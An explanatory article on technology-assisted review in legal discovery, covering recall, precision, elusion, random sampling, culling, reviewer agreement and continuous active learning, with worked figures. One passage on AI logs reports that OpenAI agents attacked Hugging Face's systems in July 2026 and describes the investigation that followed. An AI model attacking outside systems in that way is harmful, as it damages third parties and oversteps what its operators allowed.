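# Technology-assisted review and the problem of reading records at scale

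## Records too many to read, and the measures used to judge a search

In technology-assisted review (TAR), software ranks or labels the documents in a collection, guided by human judgements or instructions. TAR developed in American lawsuits, where lawyers search large stores of email and files for material relevant to a case. A federal court first approved one form of it, predictive coding, in 2012. In predictive coding, a classifier, which is a program that sorts documents, learns from examples that people have labelled. In a newer form, LLM review, a large language model labels documents from written instructions. Auditors of company accounts and investigators of AI systems also have more records than they can read, and have begun to rely on a machine reader, meaning any software that reads records in place of a person.

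The problem of having too many records to read predates email. In 1972, a dissenting appeals judge found it "mind-boggling" that IBM might have to produce 17 million pages, weighing 87 tons. Computers then removed the physical limits on storing records. The lawyers George Paul and Jason Baron estimated in 2007 that a small business that once kept one four-drawer filing cabinet now held the equivalent of two thousand. In a later antitrust case over the sweetener aspartame, the defendants gathered the equivalent of 80 million pages. Aron Ahmadia and four co-authors collect these examples in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). Grossman observes in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* that reviewing every email is typically not feasible.

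William Hamilton, in the same volume of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, recalls that law firms could expect a reviewer to code a document a minute. At that pace, a million documents would take one person about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Fifty reviewers could finish in about two months. In one case that Ahmadia and his co-authors cite, handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700 from start to finish, or roughly $2.45 a document. They also cite a 2012 RAND survey in which review accounted for 73% of the cost of producing electronic records and collection for 8%.

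### Lawsuits, accounts and AI logs

In a civil lawsuit in the United States, each side can require the other to search its own files for documents that fall within a request. This process is called discovery. The producing party, which does the searching, must give these "responsive" documents to the requesting party, except any it may withhold as privileged, such as confidential exchanges with its lawyers. The federal rules limit this duty to material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, and they require a signature certifying that the response is consistent with the rules. The producing party may have good reason to hope that the search finds nothing, and the requesting party cannot search the files itself. If the search misses evidence that would have decided the case, the requesting party may never learn that it exists.

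An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to matter to someone relying on them. The auditor seldom checks every transaction. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in an account or class of transactions. The board justifies sampling on the grounds that examining everything takes time and money, which the auditor weighs against the harm of a wrong conclusion. If the auditor misses a material misstatement, investors and lenders act on false figures that carry an auditor's approval.

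AI systems produce two main kinds of logs. Chatbots produce conversations, which number in the tens of billions for ChatGPT. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, produce transcripts that record all the messages, tool calls and results in a run. After agents at OpenAI attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and, by their own account, had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". If investigators miss or misread important records, a dangerous system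 can remain in use, or its developer can fix the wrong fault.

### Measuring a search

For a long time lawyers judged a search by how thorough it felt. Ahmadia and his co-authors describe an experiment on keyword search in a real collection, which David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985. The searchers were experienced legal practitioners who knew the material well. They believed they were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they were finding about 20%. They could not have discovered this from the search itself, because they never saw the documents they missed.

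The remedy was to borrow measures from information retrieval, the branch of computer science concerned with search. This caused confusion at first. In *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2013) complained that people used several names for one thing and one name for several things, and widely misunderstood the statistical terms. The terms are simple enough when worked through on one collection.

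Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. In a real review, nobody knows how many are relevant. The review returns 12,000 documents, 8,000 of them relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Returned by the review | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Set aside by the review | 2,000 | 986,000 | 988,000 |
| Whole collection | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

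Richness is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, and it does not depend on how well anyone searches. If 10,000 of 1,000,000 records are relevant, richness is 1%.

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. If it finds 8,000 out of 10,000, recall is 80%. A requesting party cares about this figure most, because it will not receive the relevant documents that the review missed.

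Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, in this case 8,000 out of 12,000, or 67%. Low precision costs money, since people may have to read and check the 4,000 irrelevant documents before any documents are handed over. A review can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. Returning all 1,000,000 documents would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. Some reports combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 73% in this case. The F1 score doesn't show which of the two is weak, and a weakness in one seldom matters equally to both sides in a lawsuit.

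The null set is the 988,000 records that the review set aside as not relevant. Elusion is the share of the null set that is in fact relevant, which here is 2,000 out of 988,000, or 0.2%.

The review missed 2,000 of the 10,000 relevant documents, yet its elusion was only 0.2%, which looks nearly perfect on its own. That figure means that two in every thousand documents the review discarded were relevant. It is so low because elusion divides the missed documents by the entire null set, which is enormous and mostly irrelevant. Recall divides the relevant documents found by the much smaller total of relevant documents, which gives 80% here.

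If the review had returned nothing, the null set would be the whole collection and elusion would equal richness, 1%. Elusion in this collection therefore ranges from 0% for a perfect review to only 1% for a useless one, and the review's 0.2% is a fifth of the way along that range. The overall share of correct decisions is misleading in the same way. The review decided 99.4% of the documents correctly, but returning nothing would have scored 99%.

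It follows that an elusion figure means little until someone supplies the richness. Suppose that 100,000 of the million documents had been relevant, and that the review had left a null set of about 900,000, again with an elusion of 0.2%. It would have missed some 1,800 documents out of 100,000, for a recall of 98%. Ahmadia and his co-authors, three of whom work for the review-software vendor Relativity, warn against reading an elusion of 3% as a recall of 97%. In their own example, also of a million documents with a richness of 10%, an elusion of 5% goes with a recall of 55%. The conversion takes two steps:

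- documents missed = elusion × size of the null set
- recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + documents missed)

The definition of "null set" affects what a test of elusion can detect. In some reviews, people read only the documents that the software ranks highest. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an analyst at an e-discovery vendor, uses "null set" for the unread documents alone. A relevant document that a person read and wrongly rejected is then in neither the null set nor the production, so a test of elusion cannot detect its loss.

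### What a sample can establish

In practice, some of the table's figures are unknown. The producing party knows that it returned 12,000 documents and set aside 988,000. People can read the 12,000, but filling in the other row exactly would mean reading the 988,000 as well, which the review was supposed to avoid. Reviewers therefore estimate the missing figures from a random sample, in which every document has the same chance of being picked. With any other method, the chooser's expectations influence the selection. A lawyer who picks the discarded documents that look worth checking will learn about documents of that sort but very little about the rest.

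Suppose a reader draws 2,400 documents at random from the whole collection and finds 24 relevant ones. The natural estimate of richness is 1%. A second draw might well have held 19 relevant documents, or 31, so the estimate needs a range around it. The 95% confidence interval for this sample runs from about 0.6% to 1.4%. If the reader repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true richness, but the reader cannot tell whether this one does.

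The usual approximation for the margin on either side of the estimate is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the proportion found in the sample and n is the number of documents in the sample. The size of the collection does not appear. It enters only through a correction, the square root of (N − n)/(N − 1), where N is the number of documents in the collection, and that correction is practically 1 unless the sample takes up a sizeable part of the whole. The reason is that each random pick from a collection of 1% richness has a 1% chance of being relevant, whether the collection holds a million documents or a hundred million. For a margin of two percentage points, in the worst case of a proportion near 50%, the sample sizes are these:

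| Documents in the collection | Sample needed for ±2 points |
|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | about 1,940 |
| 100,000 | about 2,350 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,400 |
| 100,000,000 | about 2,400 |

A collection ten thousand times larger needs a sample only about a quarter larger for the same margin of error, but halving the margin takes four times as many documents. Lawyers have embraced the first point, perhaps too much. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of exactly 2,399 documents, which give 95% confidence and a two-point margin.

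The fixation is a mistake when estimating recall. Recall is the proportion of relevant documents that a search finds, so only the relevant documents in the sample count towards estimating it. Yang and colleagues estimate that a five-point margin requires about 385 relevant documents. At a richness of 1%, a simple random sample would need about 38,500 documents to contain that many. The sample above contains only 24 relevant documents. If a large collection held only a handful of decisive records, such a sample would most likely contain none of them.

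A sample also supports conclusions only about the collection it came from. In the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the plaintiffs asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs and accepted 20 million for the time being, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs and hand over only those. The magistrate judge refused, partly because logs without the plaintiffs' content could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, as Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains. Unlike a search for infringing conversations, a random sample can show what share of all conversations were infringing.

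The 20 million conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes business customers, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample therefore can't be used to estimate anything about those customers or about later years. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A rate of copying measured after the filter was installed would be a poor guide to the rate before it. At a minute per conversation, one person would need more than 160 working years to read the 20 million conversations, so even this sample, a tiny part of the whole, has to be reviewed with software.

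Each of these estimates depends on a person who read some documents and classified them. The PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, the chance that a sample differs from the whole, from the risk that remains even without sampling. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk, because an auditor may examine every transaction and still fail to recognise a misstatement.

In the worked example, a lawyer who read all 12,000 returned documents and a sample of 2,400 from the null set would have read less than 1.5% of the record. That lawyer may still have to sign for the search, as an auditor signs an opinion on accounts and an investigator signs findings about an AI system. What can someone vouch for after reading so little of the record?

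## Setting the scope of a search and the standard of relevance

Anyone who vouches for a review also vouches for the decisions, made before the reading began, about which records to include and what counted as relevant. Either decision can cause the review to miss more evidence than a poor classifier would, and a recall figure may not reflect either one.

### Which records enter the review

Lawyers begin by choosing a date range and the custodians, the people whose files they will search. An email from anyone else, or from the day before the range begins, stays out of the review however important it is. An investigator of an AI system makes the same kind of choice when deciding which models, users and weeks of logs to collect.

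The next step is to remove duplicates, since an email to twenty people may sit in twenty mailboxes. Software detects exact copies by comparing a short code calculated from each file's contents. Deleting the copies loses no text, but it can lose the record of who received the email unless the software keeps a list of everyone who had it.

When Verizon acquired the telephone company MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents for its antitrust review. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, report that Verizon collected 2,319,346 documents from 83 employees. Removing duplicates left 1,600,047. A team of 225 lawyers reviewed these seven days a week for about four months, at a cost of $13.6 million, and Verizon handed over 176,440.

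Before anyone reads the collection, many parties cut it further with search terms, a step lawyers call culling. The two sides may negotiate the terms. In the government's case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, which involved more than 32 million records from the Clinton years, one query included the term "marlboro" but excluded "upper marlboro", a town in Maryland. A record that mentioned both the cigarette and the town would fail that condition.

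The losses from a cull and from the review that follows it multiply:

overall recall = share of relevant documents that survive the cull × recall of the review on what is left

In the same collection of 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 are relevant. If a cull keeps 80% of the relevant documents, 8,000 go forward. If the review then finds 80% of those, it returns 6,400, and overall recall is 64%. A reviewer who samples only the documents that survived the cull will estimate recall at 80%. That estimate is correct for those documents, but it leaves out the 2,000 relevant ones that the cull removed. Litigants have disputed in court whether a party may cull this way before using TAR.

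Reviewers can estimate the loss by also sampling the discarded documents. Suppose the cull removed 700,000 documents, including those 2,000 relevant ones. A random sample of 2,400 would contain about seven relevant documents, enough to show that the cull had removed some but too few to estimate the number precisely. Sampling cannot show what was in the files of a custodian whose files nobody collected.

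### What keyword searches miss

Culling by search terms relies on someone guessing the words that relevant documents contain. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, describe how the searchers who badly overestimated their recall chose their terms. They were searching just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, assembled for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Roitblat and colleagues identify the case as one about a San Francisco commuter train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The searchers used an IBM program called STAIRS to search the full text for words and combinations of words.

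The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into queries. For each request, a lawyer graded the retrieved documents as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching. The search ended only when the lawyer declared in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

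Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection where they expected to find relevant documents. They gave these to the lawyers to grade without revealing that they came from the samples. Over the 40 requests they measured, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The average is an upper estimate because the samples did not cover the whole collection.

The searches missed relevant documents because people had described the same things in different words. The searchers looked for "accident", but people who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. The researchers also found five different names for one device before giving up after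 more than 40 hours, with no reason to think they had found them all.

When searchers added terms to shorten an unmanageable list of results, they missed more of the relevant documents. The searcher has to think of each term, and the document has to contain it. If the chance of each is 70%, a query that requires five terms will find 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the relevant documents. The calculation treats the chances as independent, so it overstates the loss when words tend to appear together.

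The lawyers had little reason for suspicion, since on average 79% of the documents they received were relevant. Gerard Salton, an early researcher in computer search, objected that the searchers could have raised recall by broadening their queries and accepting lower precision (recounted in Grossman and Cormack, 2011, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*). If he was right, keyword searches can achieve more than 20% recall. But the lawyers would still have needed to know that their recall was low, and they believed it was high.

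### How far readers agree

Once the records have been collected, someone has to decide what the request means. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, teams test search methods on shared collections. One mock request, applied to a collection of Enron's email, covered the destruction, deletion or retention of documents. A professional reviewer judged that an automatic warning telling a user to delete unneeded items because their mailbox was nearly full was not relevant, but the senior lawyer in charge of the request counted such warnings as relevant.

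Lawyers may also deliberately change what they count as relevant. Roitblat and colleagues quote senior lawyers from TREC who said they read requests more broadly or narrowly depending on the opponent, the risk of handing documents over and how much they knew at the time. Any score for a review therefore depends on whose decisions the review is compared with.

Researchers measure agreement between two readers by their overlap, also known as the Jaccard index:

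overlap = documents that both marked relevant ÷ documents that at least one marked relevant

Suppose two people read the same 100 documents. Ann marks 10 as relevant and Ben marks 12, with 6 documents on both lists. Between them they marked 16, so their overlap is 6 out of 16, or 37.5%. They also agreed that 84 documents were irrelevant, so they gave the same answer on 90% of the documents. This figure is much higher than the overlap because it counts the irrelevant documents. If Ann's decisions are the reference judgement, Ben's recall is 60% and his precision is 50%.

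In a study from 2000, Ellen Voorhees compared the relevance judgements of three information retrieval professionals on each of 49 search topics from an earlier TREC. The primary analyst had written the topic, and two others judged the same documents, making 14,968 judgements each. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a "practical upper bound" for a search system, since people agreed with one another only to that extent.

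Roitblat and colleagues drew 5,000 documents at random from the Verizon review about two years after it ended. Two teams of five experienced reviewers each judged all 5,000 without seeing the original decisions.

*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) compares two sets of judgments that one reviewer made on the same emails. Roger Christman, Virginia's senior state records archivist, had reviewed 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration. He had decided which ones fell under a legal hold concerning the Virginia Tech shooting, which of the rest were archival records, and which of those records the state should restrict. At least two years later, he judged 2,798 of the emails again without seeing his earlier answers.

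| Study | Readers | Overlap |
|---|---|---:|
| Voorhees | Primary and second analyst | 42.1% |
| | Primary and third analyst | 49.4% |
| | Second and third analyst | 42.6% |
| Roitblat and colleagues | Original review and Team A | 16.3% |
| | Original review and Team B | 15.8% |
| | Team A and Team B | 28.1% |
| Cormack and Grossman | Archivist twice, legal hold | 80.6% |
| | Archivist twice, archival records | 60.2% |
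| | Archivist twice, restricted records | 64.2% |

The Verizon overlaps are so low partly because the teams set different thresholds. Of the 5,000 documents, the original lawyers marked 488 as responsive, Team A marked 1,209 and Team B marked 1,438. Even if Team A had marked all of the original 488, the overlap could not have exceeded 40%. Overlap was also low in a test on opioid-industry documents, where *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports 32% between an expert and a team of contract lawyers.

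A recall figure can depend more on which relevance judgements it is scored against than on the review method. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the study, settled the 1,487 disagreements between Teams A and B. Team A's recall was 49% when scored against the original review, and 77% when the same work was scored against the answers after Oot's rulings. By those later answers, the original $13.6 million review had found 216 of the 955 responsive documents in the sample, or 23%.

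### The 2011 comparison of manual review and TAR

Many lawyers thought the safest method was to have a person read every document. Grossman and Cormack challenged this with data from TREC's 2009 legal exercise, in which eleven teams searched 836,165 Enron emails and attachments for documents that matched mock requests. They used five results from two teams, the search firm H5 and the University of Waterloo, both of which combined software with human reading.

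The estimate of how manual reviewers would have done on the whole collection came from samples of about 7,000 documents per request, which law students and professional reviewers had judged for TREC. Teams could appeal the reviewers' decisions, and a senior lawyer, called the topic authority, ruled on each appeal. The decisions after appeals became the reference judgement for both sides of the comparison.

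| Average over five requests | TAR | Manual review (estimated) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| F1 | 80.0% | 36.0% |
| Documents read | 15,521 | 836,165 |

The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. Manual recall was slightly higher on the request about football gambling and 13 points higher on one about accounting, though neither difference was significant. On a request about financial forecasts, manual review found 25% of the relevant documents and TAR found 87%. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these two teams did at least as well as the manual reviewers while reading about 2% of the documents, but it does not establish that TAR in general finds more relevant documents than manual review.

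Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams they expected to do best, and Cormack had led the Waterloo work. They corrected their significance tests for having picked from eleven teams, but the result still shows what skilled teams can do, and an ordinary law firm may do worse. Critics added that the reviewers were poorly trained or supervised and understood relevance differently from the topic authority.

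The appeals raise a harder problem, because a team had no reason to appeal when it and the reviewers had made the same mistake, so such mistakes stayed in the reference judgement. The topic authority also knew which decisions were under appeal. On four requests, the appeals raised the estimated recall of the best entries from under 20% to about 80%. Cormack and Grossman reply that reviewer error could explain this rise without bias. In a collection of this size, a reviewer who wrongly accepts one irrelevant document in a hundred would mark some 8,000 irrelevant documents as relevant, and a good search would then appear to have missed them all.

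The study of the archivist partly answered the critics, because the same skilled person supplied the judgements for both methods. In a simulation, TAR reached an average recall of 93%, against 95% for his full review, and the difference was not significant. TAR's precision was five points higher. With TAR, he would have read an average of 136,993 emails instead of 310,196. However, the TAR runs benefited from his second opinion on doubtful emails, which his original review lacked.

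Cormack and Grossman also ran the simulation on Voorhees's topics and found that the human reader could lose more relevant documents than the software. The software showed the reader 94% of the relevant documents, which they call system recall, but the reader accepted only 55% of all the relevant documents, which they call end-to-end recall. Reading every document would have given 57%. A vendor who quotes system recall leaves out the relevant documents that the reader wrongly rejects, just as recall measured after a cull leaves out those that the cull removed.

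### What "as good as human review" can mean

Under a modest test proposed by Roitblat and colleagues, software is a reasonable substitute for human review if it agrees with the original review at least as often as a second human team does. Two commercial systems passed, agreeing with the original Verizon decisions on about 83% of documents, against 76% and 72% for the human teams. But the original lawyers had marked only about 9.5% of the collection as responsive, so a program that rejected every document would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. Measured by overlap, the systems still did better, scoring 20% and 23% against about 16% for the human teams, but all four scores were low.

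A more useful comparison scores the person and the software on the same documents, against the judgement of a referee who took no part in either review. Even then, a good score has limited meaning, because careful readers disagree. If two equally careful readers mark the same number of documents, and half of all the documents marked by either are marked by both, each has a recall of 67% when the other is the referee. Software that scores 67% has done as well as a second careful reader. A score of 90% would mean that it matches the referee's decisions more closely than another careful reader would, perhaps because it learned from the referee. The TREC teams could consult the topic authority before submitting their results, which may help to explain how they beat Voorhees's supposed upper bound.

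The cause of disagreement over relevance determines how much of it a better process could remove. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two requests. They attributed 65% of the misses to plain error, such as overlooking a message that included the words "I'll be shredding", and 31% to misreading the guidelines. They considered only 4% open to argument, though this was their own classification. They argued the case for human error at greater length in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*. Other researchers think relevance is inherently fuzzy, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012).

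A second look would fix much of the disagreement about relevance if carelessness were the main cause. But if relevance itself is fuzzy, someone with authority has to choose an interpretation, and in a lawsuit that can be the lawyer who signs for the search. Longer instructions may not be enough to pass that interpretation on. *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012) found no significant increase in agreement when two people were given detailed guidelines rather than a short description of the topic. Rereading the documents on which the reader and the software disagreed was more effective. On Voorhees's topics, this raised the final recall from 55% to 64% and required about 750 extra judgements per topic.

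## Training a classifier to rank documents

Predictive coding reduces how much people have to read by changing the order in which they see the documents. After each round of labeling, the classifier ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. If the ranking is good, reviewers reach most of the relevant documents early and can leave the bulk of the collection unread.

### Turning words into a score

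The software first turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every word in the collection. A common way to set the numbers is tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

weight of a word in a document = times it occurs there × log(N ÷ number of documents containing it)

N is the number of documents in the collection. Suppose that a lawsuit concerns prepay transactions, a kind of commodity deal, and that one email among a million contains these words:

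| Word | Times in this email | Emails containing it | Logarithm (base 10) | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| the | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| meeting | 2 | 100,000 | 1 | 2 |
| prepay | 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 6 |

"The" gets no weight because every email contains it, and "prepay" gets three times the weight of "meeting" because it is rarer. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, used a variant of this weighting in which each repeated mention of a word adds less weight than the last. The variant also scales every document's vector to the same length, so that long documents do not score highly merely because they contain more words.

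Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, converts the vector into a score between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is the weight of one word in the document. Each w expresses how strongly that word points towards relevance, and b is a constant. Training sets b and the w's. In one common method, the software scores a labelled document and then adjusts the w of each word in it:

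new w = old w + step size × (label − score) × x

The label is 1 for a relevant document and 0 for an irrelevant one. If a relevant document scored 0.2, it is far from its label, so the software raises the weights (w) of its words a good deal. If it scored 0.98, the software hardly changes them. The software goes through the labelled documents many times, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large.

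Suppose an email says only "The Heron schedule is ready". Heron is the code name of a prepay deal, but the reviewers don't know that yet. After scaling, the email's vector has 0.8 for "heron" and 0.6 for "schedule". In the first round, b is −3, "schedule" has a w of −0.5, and "heron" has a w of 0 because no labelled document contained it. So z is −3.3 and the score is 0.04, which puts the email far down the ranking.

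The reviewers then label a batch of top-ranked documents, and several of the relevant ones contain both "prepay" and "heron". Retraining raises the w of "heron" to 5. If the other values stay the same, z becomes 0.7 and the score becomes 0.67, and the email, which a keyword search for "prepay" would have missed, moves into one of the next batches.

Yang and colleagues point out that a score of 0.67 can be read as a 67% chance of relevance only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 67% of a large group of documents with that score would prove relevant. This assumption rarely holds exactly, but ranking doesn't require it because ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

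### Choosing which documents to label

Common training protocols differ in how they select documents for people to label. In simple passive learning, the team picks training documents at random or through its own searches, without using the classifier. Simple active learning selects the documents about which the classifier is least certain, those with scores near 0.5, on the theory that labeling clear cases would improve it little. Continuous active learning (CAL) selects the top-ranked documents.

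Under both simple protocols, training ends and reviewers then work through the documents the classifier selects. The protocol approved in *Da Silva Moore*, the 2012 case that first accepted predictive coding, had a separate training stage like this. Someone must decide when the classifier has stopped improving, which practitioners call stabilisation. CAL doesn't require this decision, because the reviewers' ordinary work supplies training labels until the review ends.

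In the 2015 version of CAL, the reviewer supplies one relevant document, called the seed, or the text of the request. The classifier also needs irrelevant examples, so the software adds 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as irrelevant. A few may be relevant, but the software draws a new 100 each round so that these errors don't persist. The first batch the reviewer labels is a single document, and each later batch is about 10% larger than the last, rounded up. By the 34th round, a batch holds 115 documents, and the reviewer has labelled about 1,100 in all.

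Small early batches correct the classifier's errors quickly, and larger later ones save computing time. Ghelani, Cormack and Smucker found in *Refresh Strategies in Continuous Active Learning* that retraining after every label makes CAL more effective but takes more computation.

### Reading a gain curve

A gain curve plots recall against the number of documents reviewed. The figures below are for an invented CAL review of a million documents, 10,000 of them relevant.

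| Documents reviewed | Relevant documents found | Recall | Relevant share since the previous row |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% | 60% |
| 15,000 | 8,500 | 85% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 9,400 | 94% | 4% |

The last column corresponds to the slope of the curve. Dividing 1 by it gives the number of documents reviewers read to find one more relevant document, which rises from 1.25 at the start to 25 by the end. The sharpest bend in the curve, called the knee, is at around 15,000 documents. A perfect ranking would reach 100% recall after 10,000 documents, while reading in random order would reach only 3% after 30,000.

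Reading across from a chosen recall gives the effort needed to reach it. In this example, 75% recall takes about 11,700 documents.

Reviewers in a real case don't know the total number of relevant documents, so they can plot only the number they have found. The curve has the same shape as a plot of the percentage found. It may flatten because few relevant documents remain, or because the classifier ranks the remaining ones badly. Rules for deciding when to stop have to account for both possibilities.

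### The 2014 comparison

In 2014, Cormack and Grossman compared the three protocols on eight simulated reviews in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. Four of the reviews used TREC requests on a collection of 723,537 Enron documents, and four came from real legal matters. When a protocol required a label, the simulation used a recorded human decision in place of a reviewer. They measured recall against a separate, more careful set of judgements.

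Each protocol used batches of 1,000 labelled documents. CAL and simple active learning began with a batch drawn from keyword search results, while simple passive learning used random documents throughout. Cormack and Grossman counted every document that a person would have had to read, in training or afterwards, to reach 75% recall. They favoured the two simple protocols by choosing, in hindsight, whichever training set size worked best.

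| Review | Richness | CAL | Most uncertain documents | Random documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC 201 | 0.34% | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| TREC 202 | 1.31% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| TREC 203 | 0.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| TREC 207 | 1.22% | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| Matter A | 0.36% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Matter B | 1.52% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Matter C | 0.48% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
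| Matter D | 3.92% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Random training did worst because relevant documents are rare. At a richness of 0.25%, a thousand random documents contain two or three relevant ones, so the classifier learns very little from them. Across all eight reviews, random training required 365,000 documents, compared with 75,000 for CAL.

Training on uncertain documents came close to CAL only with the best training set size, which a real team could not know in advance. On TREC 201, stopping training at 5,000 documents led to a total review of 7,000 documents, while stopping at 2,000 led to a total of 237,000.

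Cormack and Grossman were testing a method that Cormack had helped develop. On the four TREC tasks, the simulated reviewer's labels came from Cormack's own earlier entry, which may have favoured CAL. That objection does not apply to the four real matters, where the original reviewers supplied the labels and CAL still needed the least reading or tied for it. At most 4% of the documents in any collection were relevant, and Cormack and Grossman expect CAL to have a smaller advantage over random training where relevant documents are common.

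### The TREC Total Recall tracks

TREC's Total Recall tracks of 2015 and 2016 opened the contest to other teams. Each system submitted documents one at a time to a server, which simulated the reviewer by immediately returning whether each document was relevant. The organisers, who included Cormack and Grossman, gave every team a baseline program to use or try to beat. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2015), the baseline was the 2015 version of CAL with logistic regression in place of a support vector machine, another kind of classifier.

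Mihai Lupu, who entered variations on the baseline in 2015, found it "extremely strong" and could not consistently improve on it. The e-Discovery Team, three lawyers who combined CAL with their own searches, reported finding relevant documents more quickly and precisely than the automatic methods. But the organisers' report, *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017), concludes that no entry in either year consistently achieved higher recall with less effort than the baseline.

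In 2016 the main test used 34 topics and 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. Teams had to declare when they would have stopped. Assessors also marked the most important documents and sorted the relevant ones into 348 subtopics. In this table, R is the number of relevant documents for a topic.

| Average recall | Baseline | e-Discovery Team | Catalyst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
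| After R documents | 68% | 67% | 51% |
| After 2R + 1,000 documents | 96% | 85% | 84% |
| At the team's stopping point | 95% | 74% | 74% |
| At that point, important documents only | 97% | 82% | 84% |
| At that point, averaged over subtopics | 95% | 74% | 71% |

The lawyers' searches did about as well as the baseline at first and fell behind when the remaining documents were harder to find. A decision to stop sooner explains some of the gap at the stopping point, but not the gap after 2R + 1,000 documents. The figures for important documents and subtopics are evidence against the common worry that an automatic ranking finds routine documents and misses important ones. However, these figures are averages, and the baseline could have missed a subtopic entirely even with an average of 95%.

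The systems also had an advantage that no real review has, because the server's answers always matched the standard used for scoring. When one of three other assessors judged a sample of the documents, the baseline's recall at its stopping point fell to between 70% and 73%. Grossman and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the assessors' errors, which would lower even a perfect system's measured recall.

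### S-CAL and the cost of labelling

Under CAL, a person reads every document that the review returns, so the work grows with the number of relevant documents. A collection of 100 million documents with a richness of 1% contains a million relevant ones, and people would have to read nearly all of that million to reach high recall.

Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, proposed S-CAL, a version of continuous active learning that needs fewer labels. They later patented it. The software draws a large random sample from the collection and ranks it. Reviewers label a random part of the top-ranked batch, then the software removes the whole batch from the sample and retrains. These steps repeat, with each batch about 10% larger than the last, until the sample is used up.

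The software uses the labelled documents in each batch to estimate how many relevant documents the batch holds. If reviewers label 30 documents from a batch of 1,000 and find 12 relevant, the software estimates that the batch holds 400 relevant ones. Adding up these estimates gives an approximate gain curve for the whole collection, which the team can use to choose a cut-off score. The final classifier then labels everything.

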